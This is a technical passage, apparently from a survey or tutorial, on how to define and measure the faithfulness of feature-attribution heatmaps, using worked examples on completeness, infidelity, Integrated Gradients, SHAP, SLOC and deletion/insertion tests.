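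These two measures can disagree about which heatmap is better. Suppose that a score gives 2 points if at least one of two ears is visible and 1 point for a muzzle, so the full picture scores 3. One heatmap puts the left ear first, and another puts the muzzle first. With k = 1, the results are:

| Top feature | Score without it | Comprehensiveness | Score with only it | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
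| Left ear | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Muzzle | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The muzzle scores better on comprehensiveness and the ear on sufficiency. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves that infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can all reverse one another's rankings in this way. It treats the three measures as tests of different claims. Comprehensiveness tests whether the score depends on the top features, sufficiency tests whether those features are enough to support the score, and infidelity tests whether the attributions predict how far the score will move when the input changes.

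The choice between comprehensiveness and sufficiency can depend on how the explanation will be used. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) sorts faithfulness measures by the kind of error they detect. Comprehensiveness detects false positives, which are unimportant features that the explanation includes, and sufficiency detects false negatives, which are important features that it leaves out. False positives do the most harm to a loan applicant, who needs the outcome to change after acting on a listed reason. False negatives matter more to a scientist searching a model of protein interactions for new ideas, who can rule out false positives but will never see what the explanation omitted.

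Order-only measures cannot detect differences in the size of attributions that leave their ranking unchanged. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, compare the attributions (1, 2, 3) with (1, 1.1, 100). Removing features from highest to lowest gives the same order and the same scores for both, although only the second map presents the last feature as overwhelmingly important. Likewise, the map at the start of this section ranks A above B above C, as the correct dog-logit map does, so every order-only measure gives the two maps the same result. Yet its infidelity for single removals is 1.42, compared with 0 for the correct map.

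### Soundness, and another meaning of "completeness"

Li and colleagues respond with two measures that use the size of the attributions. They assume that attributions are never negative, and they compare the set of attributed features, which have an attribution above 0, with the set of predictive features, which carry information the model uses.

- Soundness is the share of the total attribution that falls on predictive features.
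- Completeness is the share of the predictive information that lies in attributed features.

A map is "complete" in this sense as long as no predictive feature receives 0, even if its attributions don't add up to the score. Subhash and colleagues found such clashes throughout the field, with papers using the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. "Sensitivity" can also mislead, because Yeh and colleagues use it for how much a heatmap changes when the picture changes slightly. This measures stability, and a constant map scores perfectly on it.

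Nobody can directly observe which features are predictive, so Li and colleagues infer it from the model's accuracy. They assume that if the model is less accurate with one set of features than with another, the first set contains less predictive information. To estimate soundness, they restore features in batches, starting with the highest attributions, and treat a batch as unpredictive if it barely raises the accuracy. They stop when the model reaches a chosen accuracy and compute what share of the restored attribution belongs to the predictive batches. To compare completeness, they remove all features whose attribution exceeds a threshold and measure how much the accuracy drops.

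A test of these measures on the VGG16 network used heatmaps altered so that the values changed a lot but their order hardly changed. One alteration deleted attributions and the other added spurious ones. The two altered maps had overlapping curves in a deletion test and in ROAD, a removal test that fills the gaps with estimated pixel values, but the new measures distinguished between them.

However, the definitions catch only some wrong magnitudes. For the dog logit, a map of A 3.9, B 0.1 and C 0 is perfectly sound and complete because it credits only A and B, even though it understates B tenfold. The removal threshold partly compensates, because a threshold of 0.5 would leave B in the picture, where it would keep supporting the score. Accuracy is also a questionable substitute for a score, because it depends on the correct labels and removing the evidence behind a wrong answer can't lower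 it. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using such labels to judge faithfulness, since a heatmap should explain wrong predictions as well as right ones.

### Signs and rates of change

All of these definitions except the general form of infidelity deal with features that are present or absent. Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, instead consider small changes to continuous features and separate the direction of an effect from its size.

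An attribution method is qualitatively faithful if its attributions have the right signs. When a feature has a positive attribution, raising the feature must raise the probability of the class and lowering it must lower the probability. When the attribution is negative, the reverse must hold. The method is locally faithful if this holds close to the given input and globally faithful if it holds everywhere.

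Global faithfulness is often impossible. Potyka and colleagues use an anomaly classifier whose probability is the logistic function of x², so it rises as x moves away from 0 in either direction. At x = −0.5, the probability is 0.56. Raising x to 0 lowers the probability to 0.5, but raising x to 1 increases it to 0.73. Neither a positive nor a negative attribution for x describes both changes.

For quantitative faithfulness, the attributions s(i) must also predict the size of small changes. With P(x) for the probability of the class and h for the change in the input, they require

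P(x + h) = P(x) + Σ h(i) s(i) + e(h),

where the error e(h) must shrink faster than h itself, so that e(h) divided by the length of h goes to 0. This is the textbook definition of a derivative. It follows that the gradient is the only quantitatively faithful attribution for a differentiable classifier. Any method that is locally faithful in the qualitative sense must also agree with the gradient's sign wherever both are nonzero.

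The theorem is correct, but its conclusion is largely built into its premises. It assumes a differentiable classifier, continuous features, a probability as the score and changes that shrink to nothing. Yeh and colleagues reach the gradient in the same way when they let the changes in the infidelity formula become vanishingly small. Larger changes can favour another method, as the dog's muzzle, B, shows if it can fade gradually:

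| Change to the muzzle | Actual fall in dog probability | Fall predicted by the gradient | Fall predicted by Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fades by 1% | 0.00214 | 0.00214 | 0.00231 |
| Disappears | 0.240 | 0.214 | 0.231 |

A saturated score is a more extreme case. In the network that needs only one of two inputs, the gradient is 0 when both are present. A blank map is then perfectly faithful to small changes, even though removing both inputs reduces the score to 0.

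Potyka and colleagues recommend the gradient only for some kinds of data. They attribute its noisy results on text and images to words and pixel values being discrete, so their recommendation does not cover ordinary photographs. Their experiments used tables of continuous measurements, such as features of banknotes and cell nuclei. For logistic regression, the gradient ranked the features in the same order as the model's weights, and LIME's rank correlation with the weights was at least 0.976. SHAP's correlation ranged from −0.073 to 0.272.

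The experiment shows that SHAP is a poor guide to the effect of small changes in features, but leaves open whether it is faithful to the effect of removing them. The paper interprets the mismatch between SHAP's ranking of features and their ranking by weight as a failure of faithfulness. However, the weights measure how sensitive the score is to each feature, while SHAP computes how much each feature contributes to it. A feature with a large weight and an average value should receive almost nothing from SHAP, so the two rankings can differ without either being wrong.

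### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

A strict definition of faithfulness requires a heatmap to predict how the score changes when any set of regions is removed. A picture with ten regions has 1,023 possible removals, but its heatmap has only ten numbers, one per region, to predict their effects. If no heatmap can predict every change, then every heatmap of a nonlinear classifier is unfaithful under this definition.

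Jacovi and Goldberg found that tests of faithfulness in the literature rest on three assumptions. The first is that models with the same predictions reason in the same way. The second is that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs when its decisions are similar. The third is that some parts of an input matter more than others and contribute independently. Researchers typically used one of these assumptions to construct a counterexample and then declared a method unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this unproductive because an explanation is an approximation that leaves information out. It must therefore deviate from the model's reasoning for some inputs, and anyone who looks for a counterexample will find one.

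The assumptions are also open to doubt. Adding the same amount to every logit changes the logit maps but none of the predictions, which by the first assumption would prove logit maps unfaithful. Yet each map may describe its own network's logit perfectly, so the counterexample counts only against using logit maps to explain the decision.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and kinds of input, since it might be faithful enough for some but not others. Infidelity and the faithfulness correlation fit this proposal because both give a number for each image. Neither has a threshold for sufficient faithfulness, and Jacovi and Goldberg left it to later work to define when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful.

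They also reject calling an explanation faithful because it helps people perform better. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

### Definitions in current use

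No single definition of faithfulness has become standard. DFKI's entry groups together sensitivity-n, infidelity, several correlation measures and checks of the total. Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey lists the following measures of faithfulness, each with its main weakness.

| Measure | What it compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness check | The attributions' total with the score's difference from the baseline | Methods designed to be complete pass trivially |
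| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency | The score before and after removing, or keeping only, the top features | The altered inputs may be unlike real ones |
| Infidelity | Predicted with actual changes in the score | The result depends on the chosen changes |
| Insertion and deletion | The score as features return or disappear in order | The result depends strongly on the baseline |
| Retraining | The accuracy of new models trained without, or with only, the top features | Very expensive |

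*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* argues that the search for one correct definition of faithfulness is misguided, because requiring explanations to be accurate doesn't settle what an explanation asserts. Its main example is the notice American lenders must send rejected applicants, stating the principal reasons for the rejection. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with the largest Shapley values, measured relative to an approved applicant.

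Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to the risk score only when they occur together, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value of each of the two interacting factors is 2, so a notice with two reasons names the missed payments and the inquiries. But fixing either one of the interacting factors would lower the score by 4, more than fixing the missed payments or the inquiries would. If the lender's record of credit use contained an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

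Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone does not always work. If a penalty applies whenever at least one of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so both factors appear to have no effect. Anyone who reports that an explanation is faithful therefore has to say which changes they tested and why those changes matter to the person reading it.

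## What a correct total does and does not guarantee

Completeness is a single equation, but a heatmap has one unknown for each feature. For the three-region classifier's dog logit, the attributions of A, B and C must add up to 4, so you can choose any two freely and set the third to make the total correct. In a grey picture of 224 × 224 pixels, you can choose 50,175 of the 50,176 attributions freely.

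### Wrong maps with the right total

The simplest wrong map gives every region the same value. With 4/3 per region, the total is 4, as required. In *Soft Local Completeness*, Haddad, Barkan and colleagues (2025) point out that rescaling can bring even such a flat map to the correct total, and that it still explains nothing. Making one requires only the scores of the picture and the baseline. For single removals, the flat map's infidelity is 1.56, while the correct map's is 0.

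The flat map ignores how the classifier works, but a rule can use the classifier's own terms and still go wrong. Bach and colleagues gave an example when they introduced LRP. Let the score be a constant plus one term t(i) for each feature. Their rule divides the whole score in proportion to the sizes of the terms, without their signs:

R(i) = f(x) · |t(i)| / Σ |t(k)|.

The shares add up to f(x), but they all have the same sign as f(x). The three-region classifier's margin has the terms 0, 1 and −0.5 and a constant of 0.3. The table compares the rule that produces these shares with the one Bach and colleagues consider more plausible, which gives each feature its own term plus an equal part of the constant.

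| Rule | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in proportion to absolute size | 0 | 0.533 | 0.267 | 0.8 |
| Own term plus a third of the constant | 0.1 | 1.1 | −0.4 | 0.8 |

The first map counts the cat's pointed ears, C, as evidence for "dog". The second map gives the ears the correct sign but assigns the body, A, 0.1 that belongs to the constant. Bach and colleagues conclude that preserving the score does not determine a unique map or guarantee a meaningful one. They define LRP as a set of constraints that many algorithms can satisfy and suggest adding further constraints, such as giving a larger share to an input that contributes more to a neuron.

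The rule that Otsuki and colleagues use at skip connections also ignores signs, so it has the same fault.

A correct total guarantees only a correct prediction of how far the score falls when every feature changes to its baseline value at once. More specific predictions need further conditions.

### Contribution and sensitivity in one map

One natural condition is that the map should reflect what the network computes for images close to the one being explained. Srinivas and Fleuret, in their 2019 paper on bias terms, proved that this condition conflicts with completeness.

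A network of linear layers and ReLUs divides the space of possible pictures into regions and computes a single linear function of the picture x, w · x + b, within each. Srinivas and Fleuret call a heatmap weakly dependent on the input if, within a region, it depends only on w and b. Plain gradients have this property because the gradient is w throughout the region.

If completeness means that the attributions sum to the score, it conflicts with weak dependence, because moving the picture within a region changes the score but not a weakly dependent map. The theorem covers a much looser requirement, that some formula can recover the score from the map and the picture together. The plain gradient meets this requirement when the score has no constant term, since multiplying each pixel's value by its gradient and adding the results gives the score. It fails when there is a constant, because different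 scores can then have the same gradient. For example, 2x + 1 and 2x + 3 both have a gradient of 2, but at x = 1 they equal 3 and 5.

The proof generalises this by counting. A linear function of D inputs has D weights and a bias, which makes D + 1 numbers, and the map has only D. Two different functions must therefore share a map, so the map can't determine the score. (Strictly, the count works only for maps that vary continuously with the weights and the bias. Otherwise, one number could encode two by interleaving their digits.)

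Measuring from a baseline helps only if the constants cancel. They do in a network without biases, or when the picture and the baseline lie in the same linear region. Srinivas and Fleuret regard both as corner cases.

Their example is a function of two inputs that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when neither input exceeds 1, 3x₁ + x₂ when both do, and 0 otherwise. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives the following results.

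| Input | Score | Gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 6 | (3, 1) | (2.5, 3.5) |
| (2, 2) | 8 | (3, 1) | (4, 4) |
| (4, 4) | 16 | (3, 1) | (10, 6) |

On the path to (1.5, 1.5), each input increases by 1 where the gradient is (1, 3), then by 0.5 where it is (3, 1). The first input therefore receives 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5, and the second receives 1 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5. For (4, 4), the second increase is 3 instead of 0.5, so the inputs receive 1 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 10 and 1 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 6. Both totals are correct, but the second input ranks higher at (1.5, 1.5) and the first ranks higher at (4, 4), although the same linear function applies at both points.

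Srinivas and Fleuret call the results for the two smaller inputs counter-intuitive, because the score is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂. As a statement about contributions, however, (2.5, 3.5) can be exactly right. Their function jumps to 0 when only one input exceeds 1, which no ReLU network can do. The continuous function

f = x₁ + 3x₂ + 2 max(0, x₁ − 1) − 2 max(0, x₂ − 1)

agrees with theirs wherever neither or both inputs exceed 1, and Integrated Gradients gives it the same attributions. At (1.5, 1.5), setting x₁ to 0 lowers this score by 2.5, and setting x₂ to 0 lowers it by 3.5. At (4, 4), the falls are 10 and 6. Integrated Gradients correctly predicts what happens when an input is removed, and the gradient correctly predicts what happens when it changes slightly.

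Srinivas and Fleuret trace two older disputes to this conflict. Shrikumar and colleagues criticised gradients for giving 0 to inputs whose effect has saturated, which amounts to demanding something like completeness. Kindermans and colleagues wanted something like weak dependence, since they objected that complete methods change when all pixel values shift. No heatmap can satisfy both demands, so Srinivas and Fleuret also give attributions to the network's biases, which produces more numbers than a heatmap can hold. They acknowledge that the theorem still applies to the FullGrad heatmap they draw from these numbers.

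### Guessing how the score responds

A positive attribution for a pixel may not mean that brightening the pixel would raise the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for many methods this inference can be no better than a guess. They cite a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues reasoned in a similar way, taking Shapley values near 0 to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival.

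The theorem treats the inference as a test between two hypotheses. A user who sees only the attribution wants to know which of two behaviours the score shows, such as rising or falling, as a chosen feature varies within ±δ of its present value. The chance of recognising a rising score and the chance of recognising a falling one, each for the least favourable model, add up to at most 1, which is what a coin flip achieves.

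It rests on four assumptions:

- The method is complete with respect to its baseline, which can be one input or a whole distribution.
- The method is linear. If the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature receives what it would receive from its own function alone.
- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of ±δ.
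- The possible models include functions that behave in any specified way inside the range and are piecewise linear outside it.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy the first two assumptions, and ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy the last.

The proof constructs a score that depends on only one feature. Completeness and linearity then force the attribution to equal the score at the present value minus the average score over the baseline. One can therefore choose any behaviour near the present value and still produce any attribution by adjusting the score at the baseline.

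The next table shows this for a pixel with brightness 0.5 and a black baseline of 0. Each row is a different model, and each model's score follows a straight line between 0 and 0.4.

| Score for brightness of 0.4 or more | Score at 0.5 | Score at 0 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 + x (rises) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 − x (falls) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 (flat) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 + x (rises) | 2 | 2 | 0 |

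The pixel has the same attribution in the first three models, but brightening it raises the score in one, lowers it in another and has no effect in the third. In the last model, the attribution is 0 even though the score changes with the pixel. Every complete method gives these values, because the pixel is the only feature and so its attribution must equal the total.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite an earlier proof by Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju that, for any such method, there is some neighbourhood in which the attributions don't match the model's behaviour. The new theorem places this mismatch around the very input the user wants to explain.

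A guarantee about the least favourable model could be too pessimistic about typical ones, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated an average. They considered scores of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, and compared the sign of the attribution at x = 1 with the sign of the slope there. The signs disagree for between 25% and 50% of these scores if the baseline's values average 0 and their nth powers average between ½ and 1. (The proposition as printed omits the first of these conditions, but it is necessary. With n = 2 and a single baseline of 0.8, the signs disagree for only about 2% of the scores.)

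The gradient correctly describes the effect of small enough changes, in line with the theorem of Potyka and colleagues. They add that second derivatives, which give a value to each pair of features, would describe larger changes more accurately but would take much more computation and be less compact.

Despite the theorem, a complete method's attributions can be correct about what they measure. In the first three rows of the table, the attribution of 1 is exactly how far the score falls when the pixel turns black. The mistake is to use it to predict how the score changes when the pixel gets slightly brighter.

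### Tests on trained networks

If training produced only well-behaved networks, a heatmap would reveal more than the theorem allows. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this possibility on eight datasets. Five contained tables of measurements, such as the chemical properties of wines, and three contained images (handwritten digits, clothing and the small photographs of CIFAR-10). They trained ten networks on each dataset and computed attributions for 20 examples per network.

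To find the true answers, they made 20 copies of each example, moving one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They then checked whether raising the feature increased the output, on average, compared with lowering it, and whether the output varied more with this feature than with 80% of the others. For images, each feature was a single pixel, and they sampled ten pixels per test.

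SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Integrated Gradients generally did better with a baseline that set every feature to its minimum than with a baseline of zeros (the average of the data, for tabular datasets), but both were often near chance. Three local methods, the plain gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input), did much better on some tabular datasets but were also close to random guessing on images.

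Completeness can't explain the image results, because the gradient doesn't satisfy it. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks for tabular data were simpler, so the gradient remained a good guide over a wider range. The test is also far from what heatmaps are usually used for. Changing one pixel by 10% has little effect on most image classifiers, and the SHAP program for images covers blocks of pixels instead of single ones. The experiment is therefore little evidence of whether these maps can identify a region whose removal would change the decision.

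They advise deciding on the question first and then testing the model directly. To find out whether the score responds to a feature, a user can change the feature many times and record the output. For ten watermark pixels, about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the models whose output moves by over 1% when the pixels change by 5%, without any false alarms. This calculation assumes the output never changes faster than the input, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Checking the effect of blacking out the whole watermark takes only one more run.

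### Which axioms to keep

In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) comment that Bilodeau and colleagues' negative conclusion follows when the assumptions about the model are too general. Taimeskhanov and Garreau find the axioms themselves too restrictive. They examine three axioms: completeness, linearity, and the rule that a feature that never affects the score receives 0.

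Completeness and the zero rule are enough to determine the map of any score that depends on only one feature, because that feature must receive the whole difference from the baseline. The one-pixel models in the table above have such scores, so Taimeskhanov and Garreau's version of completeness, which fixes a single baseline, still has the problem that Bilodeau and colleagues found.

Linearity then determines the map of any sum of such scores. For the dog logit, the only map that satisfies all three axioms gives 3 to A, 1 to B and 0 to C. The flat map breaks the zero rule because it gives 4/3 to C. The absolute-value rule of Bach and colleagues breaks linearity because it gives C a positive value in the margin, although −0.5C on its own would give C a negative value. A correct total, together with the other two axioms, therefore determines the map when the score is a sum of separate effects.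 When features interact, more than one map can satisfy the axioms. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both satisfy all three, but they assign different values when the score is the smaller of two inputs.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau also show that, for a smooth score, any method that satisfies the three axioms equals

∇f(x₀) · (x − x′), feature by feature, plus a remainder,

where x₀ can be any input. For a linear score, the remainder is 0 and the map is Gradient × Input, measured from the baseline. Otherwise, its length is at most LdM/2. M measures how strongly the score curves, d is the number of features, and L measures how much the attributions change when the score's values change slightly. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest that known weaknesses of Gradient × Input, such as a tendency to trace edges, could therefore extend to every method of this kind.

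The bound is too weak to establish that for real classifiers. A 224 × 224-pixel colour image has 150,528 features, so the bound on the remainder can be far larger than the attributions. The bound also requires L to be finite. L is finite for Shapley values, which use only the score's values, but not for Integrated Gradients, because adding a tiny, rapid ripple to a score barely changes its values but can change its gradients enormously.

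Small changes to the axioms lead to contradictions. If the total had to equal the whole score, with no baseline subtracted, a classifier that always returns 0.5 would need attributions that add up to 0.5, but the zero rule gives every feature 0. Another change would be to give a feature 0 if it has no effect near the picture. In the network that needs only one of two inputs, neither has any effect near (1, 1), so both would receive 0, although their total must be 1.

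Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only linearity. They first define attributions for simple functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, then build the map of any continuous score by adding up boxes. One version gives each feature the average score over all inputs in which that feature has its present value. For the dog logit, with regions that can fade between 0 and 1, A gets 4, B gets 3 and C gets 2.5. These sum to 9.5, which matches no score of interest, and C gets 2.5 even though the logit doesn't depend on it. Subtracting the average logit of 2.5 from each value gives 1.5, 0.5 and 0, which are the earlier SHAP values and have the correct total. In this example, dropping completeness and the zero rule makes the map harder to interpret.

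### Correct sums over many parts

Haddad and colleagues call completeness "neither a necessary nor sufficient condition" for a good explanation. The flat map shows that it isn't sufficient. As evidence that it isn't necessary, they cite methods such as Grad-CAM, which do well in tests of faithfulness even though their maps don't have to add up to a set total.

They propose requiring correct sums for many parts of the picture. In their example, a classifier's probability for "great grey owl" is 0.8 higher for a photograph than for a black image. The difference stays at 0.8 in three copies of the photograph, each with a different area around the owl blacked out. The attributions of the visible part must therefore add up to 0.8 in all four versions. If no attribution is negative, the whole 0.8 must lie in the central strip that is visible in every version, which contains the owl.

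Their method, SLOC, blacks out random patches of the picture, records the classifier's probability each time and fits a map to the results. Let m be a mask with |m| visible pixels and r(m) the probability of the masked picture minus that of the black image. The fitted map minimises the average over all masks of

(1 / 2|m|) · (r(m) − Σ R(i))²,

where the sum runs over the visible pixels. Two further terms reward sparse and smooth maps. Dividing by |m| means that, with a single mask and a step size of 1, one step of gradient descent closes the gap by spreading it equally over the visible pixels.

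The flat map of the dog logit shows how this works, using one mask at a time and leaving out the two further terms.

| Visible regions | Rise over the empty picture | Sum before the step | A, B, C after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 2.67 | 2, 2, 1.33 |
| C | 0 | 1.33 | 2, 2, 0 |
| A | 3 | 2 | 3, 2, 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3, 1, 0 |

The result is the correct map. SLOC itself uses all the masks together and takes 500 steps.

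When features interact, there may be no map that satisfies every mask. For the product x₁ · x₂ at (1, 1), either input alone gives a score of 0 and both together give 1. If the three masks are equally common, the map with the smallest squared error assigns ⅓ to each input. Its total is ⅔ instead of 1, so the map that best fits the masks can have the wrong total.

Haddad and colleagues compared SLOC with 14 other methods. The table gives some of their results for 10,000 ImageNet photographs and the DenseNet201 network. Deletion measures how much of the class's probability remains as the highest-ranked pixels are removed, and insertion measures how quickly it rises as they are put back.

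| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SLOC | 9.12 | 60.53 |
| Learning to Explain | 12.95 | 59.69 |
| Grad-CAM | 13.04 | 57.95 |
| RISE | 14.26 | 52.99 |
| Integrated Gradients | 11.20 | 44.08 |

Integrated Gradients, which is complete, beats Grad-CAM on deletion but loses by a wide margin on insertion. These results support the claim that a method can do well without completeness, but they don't show that completeness is useless.

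SLOC's lead is not very surprising, because the method learns from pictures with parts blacked out, and these tests also black out parts of the picture. A variant reaches 65.79 on insertion, but it picks the best map for each photograph by its insertion and deletion results, so that score is not independent evidence. More independent evidence comes from FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds with removable body parts, where the classifiers' training included incomplete birds. SLOC scored 0.78 with ResNet-50, ahead of 0.73 for the next method, but only 0.88 against 0.87 with a vision transformer. Deep Integrated Explanations did better than SLOC at matching outlines that people had drawn around the objects (an overlap of 0.66, compared with 0.56). Haddad and colleagues don't count this against SLOC, since a classifier may rely on only part of an object.

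### Correct sums for every change

Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Not All CAMs Are Complete*, seem to contradict this. They study Grad-CAM-type methods and ask which weights for the activation maps give the lowest infidelity. They prove that completeness is necessary and sufficient for this optimum. Variants based on SmoothGrad violate completeness, so they can't reach the optimum.

The word has a different meaning here. Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues (2024), in *Expected Grad-CAM*, an earlier account of the method, state the condition for one change I at a time:

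Σ I(i) Φ(i) = f(x) − f(x − I).

The attributions Φ may differ from one change to the next. Integrated Gradients satisfies the condition if its baseline is x − I. The method then combines the attributions for many changes into one set of weights. It draws its baselines from real data to avoid the problem a black baseline causes for black pixels.

The condition comes from the formula for infidelity, which averages the squared gap between the two sides. If no single map satisfies the equation for every change, the best one has to satisfy

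E[I(i) · gap(I)] = 0 for every feature i,

where gap(I) is the left side of the equation minus the right. The gaps for the changes that involve a given feature then cancel out on average. For the product x₁ · x₂, with all three removals equally likely, the best map was ⅔ and ⅔. Its gap is −⅓ when one input is removed and +⅓ when both are, so the gaps cancel for each input. Its total is 4/3, although the score falls by only 1. The map with the lowest infidelity is therefore not complete in the ordinary sense, even though complete attributions for each change are enough to construct it.

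Grad-CAM methods discard negative values, so even optimal weights don't guarantee that the heatmap a user sees will add up to a particular total.

Whether SmoothGrad is faithful also depends on the size of the input changes. For the saturated score 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the gradient is 0 at every slightly noisy copy of the input, so SmoothGrad gives 0 even though the score falls by 1 when x drops to 0. But Yeh and colleagues showed that the gradient has the lowest infidelity for very small changes, so 0 is the correct value for those.

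The two claims are therefore compatible.

| | Haddad and colleagues | Buono and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What has to add up | The finished heatmap, once | The attributions for each change, before averaging |
| Target | The probability's difference from a black image | The change in the score for each perturbation |
| Measure of success | Results on several benchmarks | Infidelity for a chosen distribution of changes |
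| Scope | Heatmaps in general | Weights in methods of the Grad-CAM type |

The remedy that Haddad and colleagues propose is close to the condition that Buono and colleagues call completeness. If a map's total is correct, any error in the sum over the visible pixels comes with an equal and opposite error in the sum over the hidden pixels. The SLOC loss of such a map is then its infidelity for the removal of random patches, apart from the weighting of the masks and the terms for sparsity and smoothness.

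## Testing a heatmap by changing the input

A correct total confirms only the predicted drop in score when every feature is removed at once. Deletion and insertion tests remove or restore parts of the picture in the heatmap's order of importance and record the classifier's score after each step.

### The procedure

A deletion test has six steps.

1. Choose the unit of removal, such as a pixel, a square patch or a larger segment.
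2. Sort the units from the highest attribution to the lowest.
3. Replace the first unit with a chosen fill, such as black, the average colour or a blurred copy, then replace the second as well, and so on.
4. Record the score after each replacement. This is usually the probability of the class that the classifier chose for the original picture.
5. Plot the score against the share of the picture removed and calculate the area under the curve. A small area means that the score fell early, as it should if the top-ranked units matter most.
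6. Repeat the test with random orders, to see what area a map with no information would get.

An insertion test starts from the fully replaced picture and restores the units in the same order, so a large area is good.

For N equal steps, with p(k) for the score after k replacements, the usual formula for the area is

area = (1/N) · [p(0)/2 + p(1) + … + p(N − 1) + p(N)/2].

The three-region classifier's dog-logit map ranks the regions A, B, C, and its margin map ranks them B, A, C. The table below shows the dog probabilities when regions are deleted in each order. The last column shows the area under the curve when regions are inserted in the same order.

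| Order | Full picture | One region removed | Two removed | All removed | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (dog-logit map) | 0.690 | 0.690 | 0.450 | 0.574 | 0.591 | 0.664 |
| B, A, C (margin map) | 0.690 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.574 | 0.511 | 0.735 |
| Average of all six orders | 0.690 | 0.642 | 0.603 | 0.574 | 0.626 | 0.626 |

The margin map's order is the best of the six on both tests. The dog-logit map's order is only a little better than a random one, because it starts with the body, A, which doesn't affect the choice between "dog" and "cat". Both curves rise at the last step, when the cat's ears disappear, so a rising curve doesn't always mean the map is bad.

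If the test recorded the dog logit instead of the probability, the areas would be 1.5 for the dog-logit map and 2.17 for the margin map, so the dog-logit map would do better. The test has to record the score that the map explains. Like other rank-based measures, the test also does not account for the size of the attributions.

Some researchers delete the least important units first, and then a large area is good. *READ* (2026) points out that this is the same test as insertion if the fill is the same, because both keep the top-ranked units. Ordinary deletion removes those units first, so it can give a different result. *EvalAttAI* (2023) reports that heatmaps that did well on deletion tended to do badly on insertion, and vice versa.

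The procedure grew out of pixel flipping, in which Bach and colleagues tested LRP on binary images by switching pixels to the opposite value. In *Evaluating the Visualization of What a Deep Neural Network Has Learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2017) extended the idea to colour photographs. They replaced patches of 9 × 9 pixels with random values, starting with the most relevant, and measured the average fall in the score. They stopped after 100 patches, or 15.7% of the picture, to limit computing time. They repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance.

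On 5,040 pictures from each of three collections, changing the input in the order given by LRP lowered the classifier's score the most. Sensitivity maps did worse than a random order on SUN397, whose pictures came from a different source than the network's training data.

### Pictures unlike any the network has seen

The main objection to these tests is that a half-erased photograph is unlike anything in the training data. The score may fall because evidence is missing or because the picture looks strange. Samek and colleagues deliberately chose random replacement values to see how the classifier behaves outside the range of natural images. They considered a region relevant if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowered the score.

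Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how much accuracy a network can lose because altered pictures are unlike the ones it was trained on. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on pictures altered in this way reached 63.53%, so the pictures still contained most of the information needed to recognise the objects, but the original network couldn't use it.

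The fill can also add evidence. *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that separates black cats from white cats. Painting a cat's fur black doesn't remove the evidence for "black cat" and may strengthen it.

The three-region classifier shows how unfamiliar inputs affect the comparison between maps. Suppose every blacked-out region lowers the dog logit by an extra 2, only because the network has never seen a black patch. The deletion area is then 0.154 for the margin map's order, 0.198 for the dog-logit map's order and 0.201 on average for a random order. A random order now gets a much smaller area than the best map did without the extra drop, and the dog-logit map's small lead over a random order has almost vanished.

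Deletion areas therefore mean little unless a random deletion order is tested under the same fill. *ICE* (2026), a framework for language models, compares each explanation with randomly selected words under identical changes and reports confidence intervals. It presents this as a way to cancel the effect of strange inputs. In the example above, the comparison shows that the dog-logit map is barely better than chance under this fill, but it can't recover the larger advantage over random that the map had without the artefact.

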